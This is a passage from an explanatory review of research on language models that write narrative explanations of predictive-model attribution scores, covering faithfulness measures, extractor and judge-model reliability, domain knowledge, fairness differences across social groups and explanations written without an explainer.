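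The way a study counts omitted values can affect its accuracy score more than the quality of the texts does. For example, texts that omit half of the values and get one in ten of the rest wrong have a value accuracy of 0.95 if omissions count as correct, 0.90 if the study leaves them out, and 0.45 if they count as misses. A reader can't compare scores from different studies without knowing how each one counts omissions and what share of values its texts omit.

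The number of features also affects the accuracy scores. If a text's only ranking error is to swap two neighbouring features, its rank accuracy is 0.50 with four features but 0.33 with three, the number that Van den Bulck and colleagues use. Their value accuracy, unlike that of the other studies, also covers any less important features that the text mentions.

Some errors escape all three measures. If a text called the applicant's 150 euros "a comfortable balance", the extractor would find no exact number to record, and He and Martens's rule would give the phrase a full score. A text could also say the loan length made only a small difference without losing any points, as long as it still ranked the loan length first, because none of the measures assesses the size of an effect.

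### How accurate were the texts?

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues took 20 cases from each of three datasets, on football awards, credit and school results. Four language models explained all 60 cases, and so did members of the research team.

All four language models had a sign accuracy of at least 0.96. Rank accuracy varied more, from about 0.82 for Llama 3 70B to above 0.90 for GPT-4o. The human writers had a rank accuracy of 0.94 to 0.97 and a sign accuracy of about 0.97. Their value accuracy was 0.93 to 0.95, lower than any language model's, so human texts are not a perfect standard either.

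The instructions made a large difference to rank accuracy. A shorter prompt with the same data but less guidance on matters such as rank and sign lowered it by 0.13 to 0.19, depending on the language model.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the language models false tables. They reversed the order of importance and flipped every sign, so a table might imply that scoring goals made a football award less likely. They then compared the texts with the original tables. Given the usual error rate, they expected only about 4% of the signs to match. Between 15% and 31% did, which means the language models had often replaced a false sign with the true one.

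In the school data, the language models most often reversed the sign for the number of classes a student had failed in the past. To match the false table, the text often had to say that past failures had helped a student pass, and the models tended to write the opposite. Here the reversal happened to restore the truth. But a real SHAP table can contain a surprising sign too, and a language model that reverses it misreports the explainer's output. The high sign accuracy on ordinary tables therefore does not carry over to cases where the scores contradict common sense.

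### Perplexity as a test of plausibility

Extraction can't settle whether the assumptions in a text are reasonable. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to measure this with perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{N-1} p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

*N* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the sentence, and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that a language model assigns to each token, given those before it. An unreasonable claim should be less probable and so have a higher perplexity. For one small language model, "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

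In a first test, the researchers edited 47 assumptions from the texts by hand to make them less reasonable. Perplexity rose, as it should, in 42 cases and fell slightly in the other five.

The perplexity measure failed on texts that language models had written from false tables. The models had to justify claims that ran against common sense, so the assumptions in their texts should have had higher perplexity. Average perplexity fell instead for Llama 3 and Mistral Large, and rose in only some runs for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

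Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because their hand edits mostly reversed the meaning of sensible sentences, whereas a language model that has to justify an odd score writes the most plausible justification it can. Perplexity thus detects crude falsehoods but misses well-written ones, which are more likely to mislead a reader. He and Martens repeated the approach in a pilot study, found only negligible differences that they could not interpret, and dropped it. The meaningless paragraph that Cedro and Martens wrote also suggests this weakness, since its perplexity was close to that of a genuine narrative.

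Similarity to human writing was not a much better test. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues converted each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely it matched the human text on the same case. Ordinary texts scored about 0.92 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Reversing the ranks and flipping the signs lowered the score by at most 0.011, because the false texts still mentioned the same features and subject, which mostly determine the score.

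### Using the errors to revise the text

An automatic check can also guide corrections. He and Martens built a system in which one language model, the Narrator, revises a text after receiving a list of its errors. They tested five designs, each with five language models, on 100 cases from five datasets. The designs differ in the feedback that the Narrator receives:

- In the Basic Design, a program names the feature and the type of error, such as "sign", but does not give the right answer.
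- In the Critic Design, the feedback also includes the correction, and a language model summarises it.
- The Critic-Rule Design gives the same corrections without the summary.
- The Coherent Design and the Coherent-Rule Design add a Coherence Agent to the two critic designs. This is a language model that suggests how to make the text flow better.

The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 after two revisions. A text counts as unfaithful if the extractor finds at least one error in it.

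| Design | Unfaithful texts | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 30 | 0.905 | 0.958 |
| Basic | 3 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| Critic | 9 | 0.960 | 0.993 |
| Critic-Rule | 8 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| Coherent | 28 | 0.860 | 0.980 |
| Coherent-Rule | 25 | 0.878 | 0.985 |

The fall from 30 unfaithful texts to 3 is the best result among the 25 combinations of design and language model. It overstates what revision would achieve in ordinary use, because He and Martens had another language model write the 100 texts four times and kept the least accurate set to leave room for improvement.

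The Basic Design did not work best with every model. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, it left 14 unfaithful texts, compared with 5 for the Critic Design. In 10 of the 14 cases, the feedback identified an error without giving the correction. Claude and GPT-5 could usually work out the correction from the SHAP table in their original instructions.

The task was harder when the texts covered eight features instead of four, with rank accuracy between 0.66 and 0.78 before revision. After two revisions with the Critic-Rule Design, accuracy reached 0.97 with DeepSeek but only about 0.80 with Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium 3.1.

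### What editing for coherence cost

Adding the Coherence Agent lowered rank accuracy in nine of the ten combinations and left it unchanged in the other. The largest falls were from 0.897 to 0.748 with Mistral Medium 3.1 and from 0.865 to 0.730 with Llama.

In one credit case, the text discussed the features in order of importance, so a negative factor came between two positive ones. The Coherence Agent flagged this as disjointed and suggested discussing all the positive factors first. The new order may read better, but it no longer follows the SHAP ranking. In other cases, the agent suggested reversing a feature's influence because the opposite seemed more logical.

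Part of the gap between the designs comes from the set-up. The two designs with a Coherence Agent kept revising every text until the last round, so they had more chances to introduce errors into a correct text than the other three, which stopped once the extractor found no errors. He and Martens judged the gain in coherence only by reading examples, so their results measure the loss of accuracy from editing but not how much the texts improved.

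Errors in rank order also matter less than errors in sign. A wrong sign always misinforms the applicant about whether a feature counted for or against them. Listing all the unfavourable factors before the favourable ones misinforms them only if the text presents this as the order of importance.

### When the extractor is wrong

An extractor can report errors that aren't there or miss real ones. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested GPT-4o as an extractor for both problems. They created 60 faulty texts by shuffling the SHAP values among the features before a language model wrote each text, and GPT-4o found a wrong rank or sign in all of them. It also flagged 8 of the 60 human-written texts. Seven of these contained a mistake or an ambiguity, so GPT-4o wrongly flagged one of the 53 correct texts.

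The first test was easy because shuffling the values usually creates several errors at once, and the extractor passed if it noticed any of them. The test does not measure how often an extractor would overlook a single wrong sign in an otherwise correct text. The second test depends on the first, because the researchers assumed that the 52 texts without a flag were correct.

Van den Bulck and colleagues, who compare errors between social groups, checked their extractor more directly. As the extractor, they used a language model from a company whose models had written none of the texts, because language models tend to favour writing by models in their own family. They compared its records with 100 randomly chosen texts and found that it had recorded everything correctly for 94 of them. The six errors were three wrong values, a wrong sign, a wrong choice of top features and a missed probability.

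False alarms were a bigger problem for He and Martens. When they allowed up to ten rounds instead of three, the five language models still flagged a total of 27 texts at the end. The researchers read these texts and judged 23 of the flags to be false alarms. They did not search for missed errors and relied on the earlier result of 60 out of 60.

Many false alarms arise from vague wording. One football text mentioned the features in the right order but said the second had "slightly" improved the team's chances and called the third a "minor" boost. Language models differed on which of these was more important. Another text also had the right order but introduced its least important feature with "most critically", so the extractor reasonably gave that feature a higher rank. The Narrator then received feedback to reorder sentences that were already in order and to change nothing else, so the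 text stayed the same.

The choice of extractor can shift the results. Before any revision, the rank accuracy of the same 100 texts ranged from 0.830 to 0.922, depending on the run and which language model did the extraction. That range is wider than the 0.055 gain that the Critic Design achieved with Claude. With Claude as the extractor, the accuracy was 0.905 in every run.

To reduce such errors, He and Martens had all five language models extract the information independently and took the majority answer. Overall accuracy rose in 19 of the 25 combinations, fell in five and stayed the same in one. With Claude and the Basic Design, the number of unfaithful texts fell from 3 to 1. But voting only helps if most of the extractors are right. In the 18 false alarms that remained with Claude, two extractors were right in ten cases, one in four, and none in four. DeepSeek was right in 13 of the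 18 but was outvoted. Three of the five falls in accuracy occurred with DeepSeek, whose own extractions were better than the majority's.

He and Martens also use the same extraction step to guide the revisions and to score the results. If the Narrator replaces "slightly improved" with "was the second most important factor", the extractor may stop reporting an error that was never there. The faithfulness score then rises, although the text has only become clearer. The clearer wording may well help readers, but the fall from 30 to 3 combines this effect with the correction of real errors.

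Fixed rules can replace some of the extractor's work, but they work poorly on free wording. Musicco and colleagues scored the same short texts in two ways, and obtained a sign score of 0.075 with a program that searches for set phrases and 0.999 with a language model. Developers can also make the text easier to check. The system in *PONTE* (2026), for example, requires the language model to put tags around its numbers so that a program can find them.

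*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a system that combines the two approaches. A language model writes an explanation and then lists the factual claims in it. A program checks each number against the data. The system uses the same language model again to check claims about meaning that a program can't verify alone. Because the model might confirm its own mistakes, the developers restricted its answers with fixed rules and lists of permitted synonyms.

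### Judge models

A researcher can also have a language model score or rank whole texts in place of human raters, rather than extract individual facts from them. Such a model is called a judge model, and Explingo's Grader is one example. A judge can assess qualities that no table contains, such as tone, but a developer cannot tell from a score of 3 out of 5 which feature is wrong. He and Martens decided against using a judge to score coherence because its scores depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and can be inconsistent.

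How much judge models agree can depend on the intended reader. Musicco and colleagues had three judge models from different companies rank 14 texts for each case. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was between 0.82 and 0.90 for texts aimed at patients and data scientists, but for texts aimed at clinicians it was only 0.34 on one dataset and 0.45 on the other. High agreement shows only that the judges had similar preferences. The study's human readers rated texts from only one system, so their answers can't confirm the judges' rankings.

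*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) compares a judge model with clinicians. Both assessed 50 pairs of written explanations of predictions about patients. In each pair, one text came from the paper's new explainer and the other from an existing one. The table shows how often each side preferred the new explainer, preferred the existing one, or called a tie:

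| Quality | Clinicians' majority (new / existing / tie) | Judge model (new / existing / tie) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in medical concepts | 39 / 4 / 7 | 33 / 15 / 2 |
| Usefulness for action | 23 / 9 / 18 | 32 / 18 / 0 |
| Faithfulness | 4 / 4 / 42 | 15 / 11 / 24 |

On the first two qualities, the judge and the clinicians favoured the same explainer overall, but on individual pairs they agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged −0.03 for reasoning, −0.01 for usefulness and 0.08 for faithfulness. The clinicians agreed little more with one another, so their individual verdicts are a weak standard for testing a judge. The paper attributes the low agreement to small differences in quality and to raters' different habits in calling ties.

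The paper also reports that the judge matched the clinicians' overall preference on all three qualities, but the clinicians had no overall preference on faithfulness. They rated it a tie in 42 of the 50 cases, even with access to the explainers' original analyses.

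## What does domain knowledge add, and what does it distort?

An explanation can match the attribution scores exactly and still mean little to its reader. "Credit history lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points" is accurate, but an applicant may want to know what counts as credit history, whether five clean years is a lot, and why credit history matters. Those answers require knowledge of lending, and adding that knowledge to the explanation can introduce errors.

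### Why scores alone rarely make sense

*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) draws on projects in five fields. In one project, social workers received a risk score, and each feature's contribution to it, to help them decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The model was linear, with more than 400 features that people had chosen by hand and named in ordinary language. Even so, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation. One feature was called "role of child is sibling is FALSE". The social workers saw no connection between abuse and some other features, such as whether the family received food aid.

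Experts may also need to know what range is normal for a value. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of explanations for heart specialists, most participants found SHAP charts intuitive after a brief introduction, although one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Participants recommended adding normal ranges or thresholds. A SHAP value can show that a laboratory result raised the estimated risk, but not whether a doctor would consider the result abnormal.

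### Five ways for knowledge to enter the text

- Feature descriptions tell the language model what each column in the data means. They matter most where a label misleads. In the German Credit data, over 40% of approved applicants have a credit history with the label "critical".
- Comparisons with typical cases show whether a value is high or low. The choice of comparison group matters. Suppose approved loans average 18 months and all loans average 21. A text could then call a 20-month loan long, while SHAP, which starts from the overall average, scores it as lowering the risk.
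- Ontologies and knowledge graphs store facts as links between concepts, for example that pneumonia is a lung disease.
- Retrieved documents are passages that a search program finds and adds to the prompt, as in *PONTE*. This technique is known as retrieval-augmented generation.
- The language model's general knowledge comes from its training and enters the text without anyone supplying it.

A developer can inspect the first four before the language model writes anything. General knowledge has no source to inspect, and it affects the text even when the developer also uses the other methods.

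Bayer, Lohr and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, built a knowledge graph for a factory robot that places screws in holes. The graph links predictive models to their training data, tasks and explanations. To answer a question, a language model picks a starting point in the graph and follows links until it has enough information or finds nothing new. Twenty people with professional experience in AI gave the answers middling to high ratings for helpfulness, structure and length. The researchers had already checked the facts in the answers, so the ratings cover only presentation. Participants rated only this system's answers, so the study does not show how much the graph improved them.

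### NEURON

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, present a system that estimates whether a patient in intensive care with acute heart failure will die in hospital. It starts from 18 features, such as age, heart rate and urine output, and uses clinical knowledge in both the prediction and the text.

NEURON uses SNOMED CT, an ontology that arranges clinical terms in a hierarchy, to help predict which patients will die. It converts the terms in a patient's record into 32 numbers that reflect their place in the hierarchy, and counts how many terms fall into broad categories. This information slightly improved the predictions of four types of model. Their AUC (the probability that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived) rose from 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77. But the 32 numbers have no readable meaning, so the written explanation has to treat them as a single unnamed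 factor.

For the text, the prompt combines five sources:

1. the features with the largest SHAP values, with their directions
2. the patient's measurements, each compared with a threshold
3. SNOMED CT facts about the terms in the patient's record
4. a table, compiled from medical literature, of each feature's usual thresholds and expected effect on risk
5. clinical notes from the patient's stay

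Ordinary program code generates the passages on SHAP values and measurements, to reduce the risk that the language model invents information. The model then writes a structured text that ends with an overall interpretation. In the paper's example, this interpretation attributes the patient's low oxygen level to probable fluid in the lungs and recommends more breathing support.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared these narratives with a plain text version of the SHAP values. A judge model, gpt-oss:20b, scored both from 0 to 1:

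| Quality | SHAP text | NEURON narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

Chandrasekaran and colleagues call these scores "human-aligned", but no clinician took part, and they plan a human assessment as their next step. The scores are averages over 30 runs on fixed patient data, so they show how much the results vary between runs rather than how well NEURON works across patients.

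Sensemaking improved the most, while faithfulness hardly changed. But sensemaking was defined partly by whether the explanation constructs an interpretive narrative, which a plain list of SHAP values is not meant to do. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the retrieved knowledge from the effect of fluent prose, because it did not include a narrative written without retrieval.

Another of the paper's measures rates a text's clinical plausibility by comparing its claims with the expected effects in the table, and a contradiction scores zero. If SHAP finds that a feature had an unexpected effect on a prediction, a text would therefore lose points for reporting it correctly.

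Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that retrieval and explicit rules also did not stop the language model from adding information that none of the five sources supported. In some runs, the output from a smaller language model described the patient as receiving two heart drugs when neither appeared in the data.

### Reasons that are true of the world but not of the model

Domain knowledge often enters a text as a cause. Suppose the explanation of the invented loan refusal states that loan length raised the estimate because a long loan strains a budget. This sentence contains three claims:

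- Loan length raised the model's estimate. The SHAP table supports this.
- Long loans strain budgets. This is a claim about borrowers, which research on borrowers could confirm.
- The model raised its estimate because long loans strain budgets. Nothing in the table supports this.

The model has no feature for budget strain. It learned only that long loans and default went together in the lender's records. Long loans may have strained budgets, or the lender may have given them mainly to customers it already considered risky. Either history could produce the same model, SHAP value and explanation. If long loans do strain budgets, they would do so even if the model ignored loan length, so the truth of that reason is not evidence about the model.

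A sensible reason can also hide a fault, because a reader convinced by it is less likely to investigate. A loan officer who sees only that loan length added 20 percentage points to a prediction may ask why and discover a quirk in the records.

The accuracy measures for rank, sign and value do not check the reasons a narrative gives for a feature's effect. The German Credit narrative that Van den Bulck and colleagues rate as fully faithful explains that a low balance signals a "limited financial cushion, which raised concerns" about repayment. The narrative added these concerns, since the credit model only computed a probability. It also attributes the favourable effect of the applicant's credit history to how many approved borrowers share it, but SHAP does not derive its scores from that share.

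*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) collects causal misreadings from published applied papers, such as the claim that a feature with a higher score matters more for the real-world phenomenon. Standard attribution methods do not support that claim without strong assumptions about how the data arose, and a causal reading requires a separate, explicit causal model.

Attributions can also leave out a real influence. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) explain a credit model in which the lender's own loan grade is the second most important feature overall and a past default ranks 16th of 17. They say the grade already reflects past defaults, so a separate default feature adds little to the model. An explanation covering only the top features would omit the defaults, and so could be "accurate about the model and still misleading about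 the decision". Adding a sentence on how the lender sets its grades would tell the applicant something true and important.

### When general knowledge overrides the scores

A language model's general knowledge can also change what the text reports. Language models restored signs that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had flipped. The researchers related this to the models' known tendency to rely on their training when the prompt contradicts it.

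Pratama and Tseng document a similar error with genuine scores. An applicant who earned $92,000 asked for a loan of the same amount for a business venture, and the credit model put the risk of default at 94%. The size of the loan raised the risk by far the most, while income, age and loan purpose each lowered it. A small language model, Phi-2, wrote that income, age and purpose had all raised the risk, and did not mention the size of the loan.

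Pratama and Tseng attribute the errors to prior knowledge, for example that ventures are speculative and high incomes are good. This fits the error about the venture but not the one about income, where prior knowledge and the scores both indicated that the income should help. A better explanation may be that the language model had to explain a high risk and presented whatever it mentioned as a cause. This single example does not show how often such errors occur.

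The usual direction of a feature's effect is a poor guide to individual predictions. Among 100 applicants whose predictions Pratama and Tseng explained, income affected the prediction in its more common direction for only 53. A language model that used general knowledge to state the direction of income's effect would often be wrong, whichever direction it gave.

### A study of fairness in narratives

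Van den Bulck and colleagues use the term plausible falsehood for a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the explainer's output. They investigated whether such errors affect some social groups more than others, and whether narratives also differ in content and tone. They used four datasets from credit, employment and education, which the EU AI Act treats as high-risk areas:

| Dataset | Prediction | Decision to explain | Threshold |
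|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Bad credit risk | Loan refused | 25% |
| Saudi employees | Leaving the company | Promotion refused | 40% |
| Portuguese students | Failing the final year | Compulsory remedial classes | 10% |
| Law students | Failing the bar exam | Law school place refused | 50% |

The decisions in the last three rows are hypothetical. For each dataset, the researchers trained a predictive model without protected attributes such as sex, race, age and health. They selected 100 people with unfavourable decisions, and five language models explained each decision under three conditions. The prompt disclosed the person's protected attributes, withheld them, or replaced one with a different value, such as presenting a woman as a man. When it disclosed them, it also stated that the predictive model had not used them.

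Five comparisons between the resulting texts help to locate the cause of a difference:

| Comparison | Texts compared | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Two groups, attributes disclosed | The groups receive different texts |
| Indirect | Two groups, attributes withheld | Other features are enough to cause a difference |
| Disclosure | The same people, attributes disclosed or withheld | Disclosing the attributes changes the text |
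| Direct | The same people, real or swapped attribute | The value of the attribute changes the text |
| Value | For example, women presented as men, and actual men | Other features cause a difference even under the same label |

After correcting for the large number of tests, Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 significant differences in how faithful the texts were to the explainer, 34 in the features they mentioned, and 6 in their tone.

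### Two sources of plausible falsehoods

Faithfulness varied widely between the language models. The table gives their sign accuracy with the attributes disclosed, and how many of the 19 differences each produced:

| Language model | Price per million output tokens | Sign accuracy | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $7.50 | 98.6% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | $4.00 | 94.4% | 0 |
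| Mistral Large | $0.75 | 89.7% | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.30 | 71.2% | 11 |
| Ministral 14B | $0.10 | 76.2% | 5 |

In 86% of the sign errors, the text presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two smallest models did this with more than half of favourable features, while Claude did it with 3%. Van den Bulck and colleagues attribute these errors to two causes.

One source of distortion is the language model's prior expectations. In the Saudi data, one to five years of work experience counted in the employee's favour in every case. GPT-4o mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". That may be true of employees in general, but the predictive model had learned a different pattern.

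The error did not depend on the employee's sex, but it affected women more because 53% of them had this much experience, compared with 26% of the men. GPT-4o mini gave the correct sign of the most important feature for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. It was also correct for only 34% of employees aged 21 to 30, compared with 67% of older ones. Presenting the younger employees as older left their figure almost unchanged, at 32%, which confirms that the cause was their experience, not their stated age.

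Expectations also affected the ranking of features. In the German Credit data, GPT-4o mini tended to present the applicant's checking account as the most important feature whatever its SHAP rank. It ranked first by SHAP for 57% of men and 38% of women, so the top feature in the texts was correct for 90% of men and 65% of women.

The other source is the need to justify the decision. For a third of the students, all three main features pointed towards passing, so the prompt contained no obvious reason for the remedial classes. In these cases, Ministral and Mistral Large described favourable features as risks. Some students who had never failed a class read that they had "faced challenges in the past". An accurate explanation would have been that the main features counted in the student's favour but the estimate was still above the limit.

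Students in poor health were in this position more often than others (44% against 25%). When the prompt omitted health, Mistral Large's sign accuracy was 83% for these students and 92% for students in good health. The problem may be rarer in practice, because the researchers set the thresholds to get enough unfavourable decisions. At a threshold of only 10%, a student can receive an unfavourable decision even if every main feature lowered the estimate.

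GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts. It told Saudi employees who had received job offers from other companies that they had received few, and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role. It had replaced their real value for job offers with the most common one among employees the model had approved for promotion.

These two sources do not explain everything. Van den Bulck and colleagues list the cause of six of the 19 differences as unclear.

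### What disclosing race, sex or health changed

Differences in what the texts mention came mainly from the protected attributes. Claude, which had the highest sign accuracy, produced half of these differences. In the law data, it often added a disclaimer that "your gender and race played no role in this decision". The disclaimer appeared in 38% of texts for non-white applicants and 12% of texts for white applicants. When the researchers presented the non-white applicants as white, the rate fell to 10%.

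The disclaimer is true, but it takes up space in a text of at most 250 words. Claude's texts for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the prompt disclosed race, and 28.0% when it didn't. The law data contain only three such features, so the average fell from about 0.8 to 0.4 features per text. The disclaimers probably don't account for the whole drop, because even if the 38% of texts with a disclaimer had mentioned none of these features, the remaining texts would average 23.7%, still below 28.0%.

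Giving GPT-4o mini information about students' health led to false statements. It mentioned health in 27.9% of texts for students in poor health but in only 1.8% of those for students in good health. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as affecting the outcome, although the prompt stated that the predictive model had not used it. When healthy students were described as unhealthy, the share of texts that mentioned health rose from 2% to 44%.

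Some differences in content may be legitimate because they reflect something real about the applicant, which a disclaimer that depends on race does not. For example, the texts mentioned undergraduate grades more often when those grades were above the average for accepted applicants, and more women than men had such grades. Van den Bulck and colleagues regard this difference as possible personalisation.

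To measure tone, the researchers counted positive and negative words from a standard list:

$$S = \frac{n_{\text{pos}} - n_{\text{neg}}}{n_{\text{pos}} + n_{\text{neg}}}$$

*S* runs from −1, when all the listed words in a text are negative, to 1, when all are positive. In the student data, GPT-4.1's texts averaged 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys. The girls' average fell to 0.36 when the prompt presented them as boys, and the groups did not differ significantly when sex was withheld. GPT-4o mini also wrote more negatively about older loan applicants when the prompt gave their age as 25, and about healthy students when the prompt described their health as bad.

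These shifts are small. In a text with 25 listed words, a fall from 0.44 to 0.36 means one word changes from positive to negative. The list was made for product reviews, and it counts "risk" as negative even where the word only names the prediction. The study did not test whether readers notice such differences.

### A more faithful model, or less information?

Van den Bulck and colleagues compare two remedies, the first of which is to use a more faithful language model. Claude and GPT-4.1 made fewer errors for all groups, and neither showed a significant difference in faithfulness between groups. However, using a more faithful model does not solve the other problems. Claude wrote most of the disclaimers, and GPT-4.1 produced the clearest difference in tone.

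The second remedy, withholding the protected attributes, removed almost all mentions of them and most of the differences in tone. But it cannot correct a text that misreports the effect of a woman's work experience, because that error depends on her experience and not on her stated sex. Withholding the attributes can also add errors. GPT-4o mini replaced the value for outside job offers in 20 of 38 cases when the attributes were withheld, compared with 6 when the prompt disclosed them. The share of feature values it stated correctly for women fell from 95.6% to 84.2%, and the study does not explain why.

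The study found significant differences between social groups in every setting except the one that combined the two remedies, where Claude or GPT-4.1 wrote the texts and the attributes were withheld. This exception is limited evidence that the combination removes the differences. Most groups contained 40 to 60 people, so the study could have missed smaller differences, and it used a single prompt template and one text per case.

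The combination also creates practical problems. A medical explanation may need to mention the patient's age or sex to make sense. The most faithful models were also the most expensive, and using them means sending an applicant's profile to an outside company. A bank can avoid this by running a small model on its own computers, but the small models in this study made the most errors and had the most group differences in faithfulness.

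## Can a language model explain a prediction without an explainer?

XAIstories, Explingo and NEURON all use a language model to put an explainer's scores into words. Other systems have no explainer, so the program that writes the text also has to supply the reasons. Researchers have tried this in three ways: training a text generator on sentences that people wrote, asking a language model to explain another model's prediction, and asking a language model to explain its own answer.

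### Generators trained on human sentences

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built a program that names the species of a bird in a photograph and gives a reason. It might call a bird a western grebe because of its long white neck, pointed yellow beak and red eye. They distinguish "introspection" explanations, which describe how the model determined its output (for example, which part of the network responded strongly), from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output. They chose justification because it may be more useful to people who don't know how computer vision works.

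Their generator receives the predicted species and a numerical summary of the photograph from a bird classifier. It learned from 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each with five sentences written by people. Training rewarded it for reproducing those sentences and for writing sentences specific to a species. To measure how specific a sentence was, a second program read only the sentence and estimated the probability of the correct species. This program identified the species from 59% of the generator's sentences, compared with 22% for a generator that had learned only to describe photographs. Two experienced bird watchers ranked sentences from five versions of the generator on 91 photographs. The full version had the best average rank, but its lead over the description-only version was small (2.78 against 3.11).

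The people who wrote the training sentences were describing birds, not explaining classifications. The program presents a description as a reason by putting the species and the word "because" in front of it. When Hendricks and colleagues gave the program a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a colourful species, the text mentioned colours that weren't in the photograph, so the label had partly determined the evidence cited. Even an accurate sentence may not give the classifier's reason. For example, it may correctly mention a bird's red eye when the classifier relied on the water behind the bird.

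In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) deliberately gave up accuracy about the decision process. They wanted a program that plays the arcade game Frogger to explain its moves as a human player would. Twelve people thought aloud while playing, which produced 225 pairs of a move and a reason. The researchers used these pairs to write rules that generate a suitable sentence for any situation, then trained a network on the results. The network's input is the move and the state of the game before and after it.

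On three maps, the network's sentence matched the right rule in 69% to 80% of cases, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common rule. The score measures whether a sentence suits the situation by the players' standards, not whether it explains the program's choice. The network's input doesn't include the values the program used to choose its move, so two programs that made the same move for different reasons would get the same sentence. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), a follow-up on the same game, considers limiting the generator to the part of the board the playing program uses. This rules out reasons based on obstacles outside that area, but the generator still learns from what people say about their own play.

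Fifty-three adults watched three robots make identical moves in a disguised version of the game. One gave human-style reasons, one announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. Participants ranked the robot that gave reasons significantly higher for satisfaction than the other two. One participant felt able to "get into" its mind, although its sentences came from rules about how people play.

### Asking a language model about another model

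A language model can write reasons for a prediction without special training. In the simplest approach, the user gives it the features of one case and another model's prediction, and asks which features mattered most. But this can't be worked out from a single case. In the invented loan refusal, a model that relies heavily on loan length and a model that doesn't use it could both estimate a 60% risk. A language model given only the application and the estimate has to use its general knowledge of lending instead.

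Worked examples in the prompt can add information about the model being explained. *In-Context Explainers* (2023) reports that language models given such examples explained other models about as well as standard explainers did. In *Mind the XAI Gap* (2025), Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues tested how much the examples contribute.

The researchers used activity, sleep and health data from 71 people. A clustering program, which groups similar records, divided the data into two groups, which the researchers labelled positive and negative well-being. They then trained a classifier to reproduce the groups, which it did with 99% accuracy, and explained its output with LIME. On 20 randomly chosen records, LIME's simple local model matched the classifier closely, with an average fidelity of 0.93.

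Each worked example in the prompt consists of a record, its group and the LIME scores. The language model then receives a new record and its group, without LIME scores. It has to produce a list of feature importances for experts and a paragraph for lay readers in a single response. This saves running LIME on every new record. The table shows how well the language models' rankings agreed with LIME's on 20 records, measured by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relationship:

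| LIME examples in the prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| One | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Several | 0.74 | 0.92 |

Without an example, Llama's rankings were unrelated to LIME's. In one case, its output attributed the rankings to correlations, although a single record contains no correlations. Almost all of the improvement came from adding the first example.

One example shows which features LIME ranked highly for one person, but little about how the classifier treats different people. If LIME's rankings are similar from record to record, a language model could get a high correlation by copying the order in the example. Paraschou and colleagues compared prompts and language models, but did not test a program that only copies the example. The 0.92 correlation therefore shows that the method can reproduce LIME's rankings on data like these, but not that the language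 model worked out anything about the new record. If the model is copying, it will do worst on unusual records, where an explanation may matter most.

Agreement with LIME also shows only that an explanation is faithful to LIME, not that it is faithful to the classifier. The classifier is itself a stand-in for the clustering program that formed the groups.

Another problem is that the paper's example paragraph for lay readers presents a reason for a person's label as a possible cause of how they feel. It suggests that the person's low step count and exertion "may be contributing to their negative well-being". But the clustering program had used physical activity to form the groups, so inactivity is part of what put the record in the group labelled "negative well-being".

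Paraschou and colleagues also asked 56 people, 39 of them from science and technology fields, to rate the paragraph and a LIME chart on a scale from −3 to 3. The practical score combined supportiveness, ease, efficiency and clarity.

| Comparison | LIME chart | Language model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups (25 saw the chart, 31 the text) | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Everyone saw both | −0.16 | 1.00 |

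The difference was significant in the side-by-side comparison but not between the separate groups. Part of the side-by-side gap came from a lower rating for the chart, perhaps because it looked harder to read next to a paragraph. Neither comparison produced a significant difference in how enjoyable or interesting people found the explanations. The study shows that people found a paragraph easier to use than a chart when they saw both. It did not test whether they understood the classification. It also did not include a paragraph written from LIME's actual scores, which would have shown whether leaving out the explainer made a difference.

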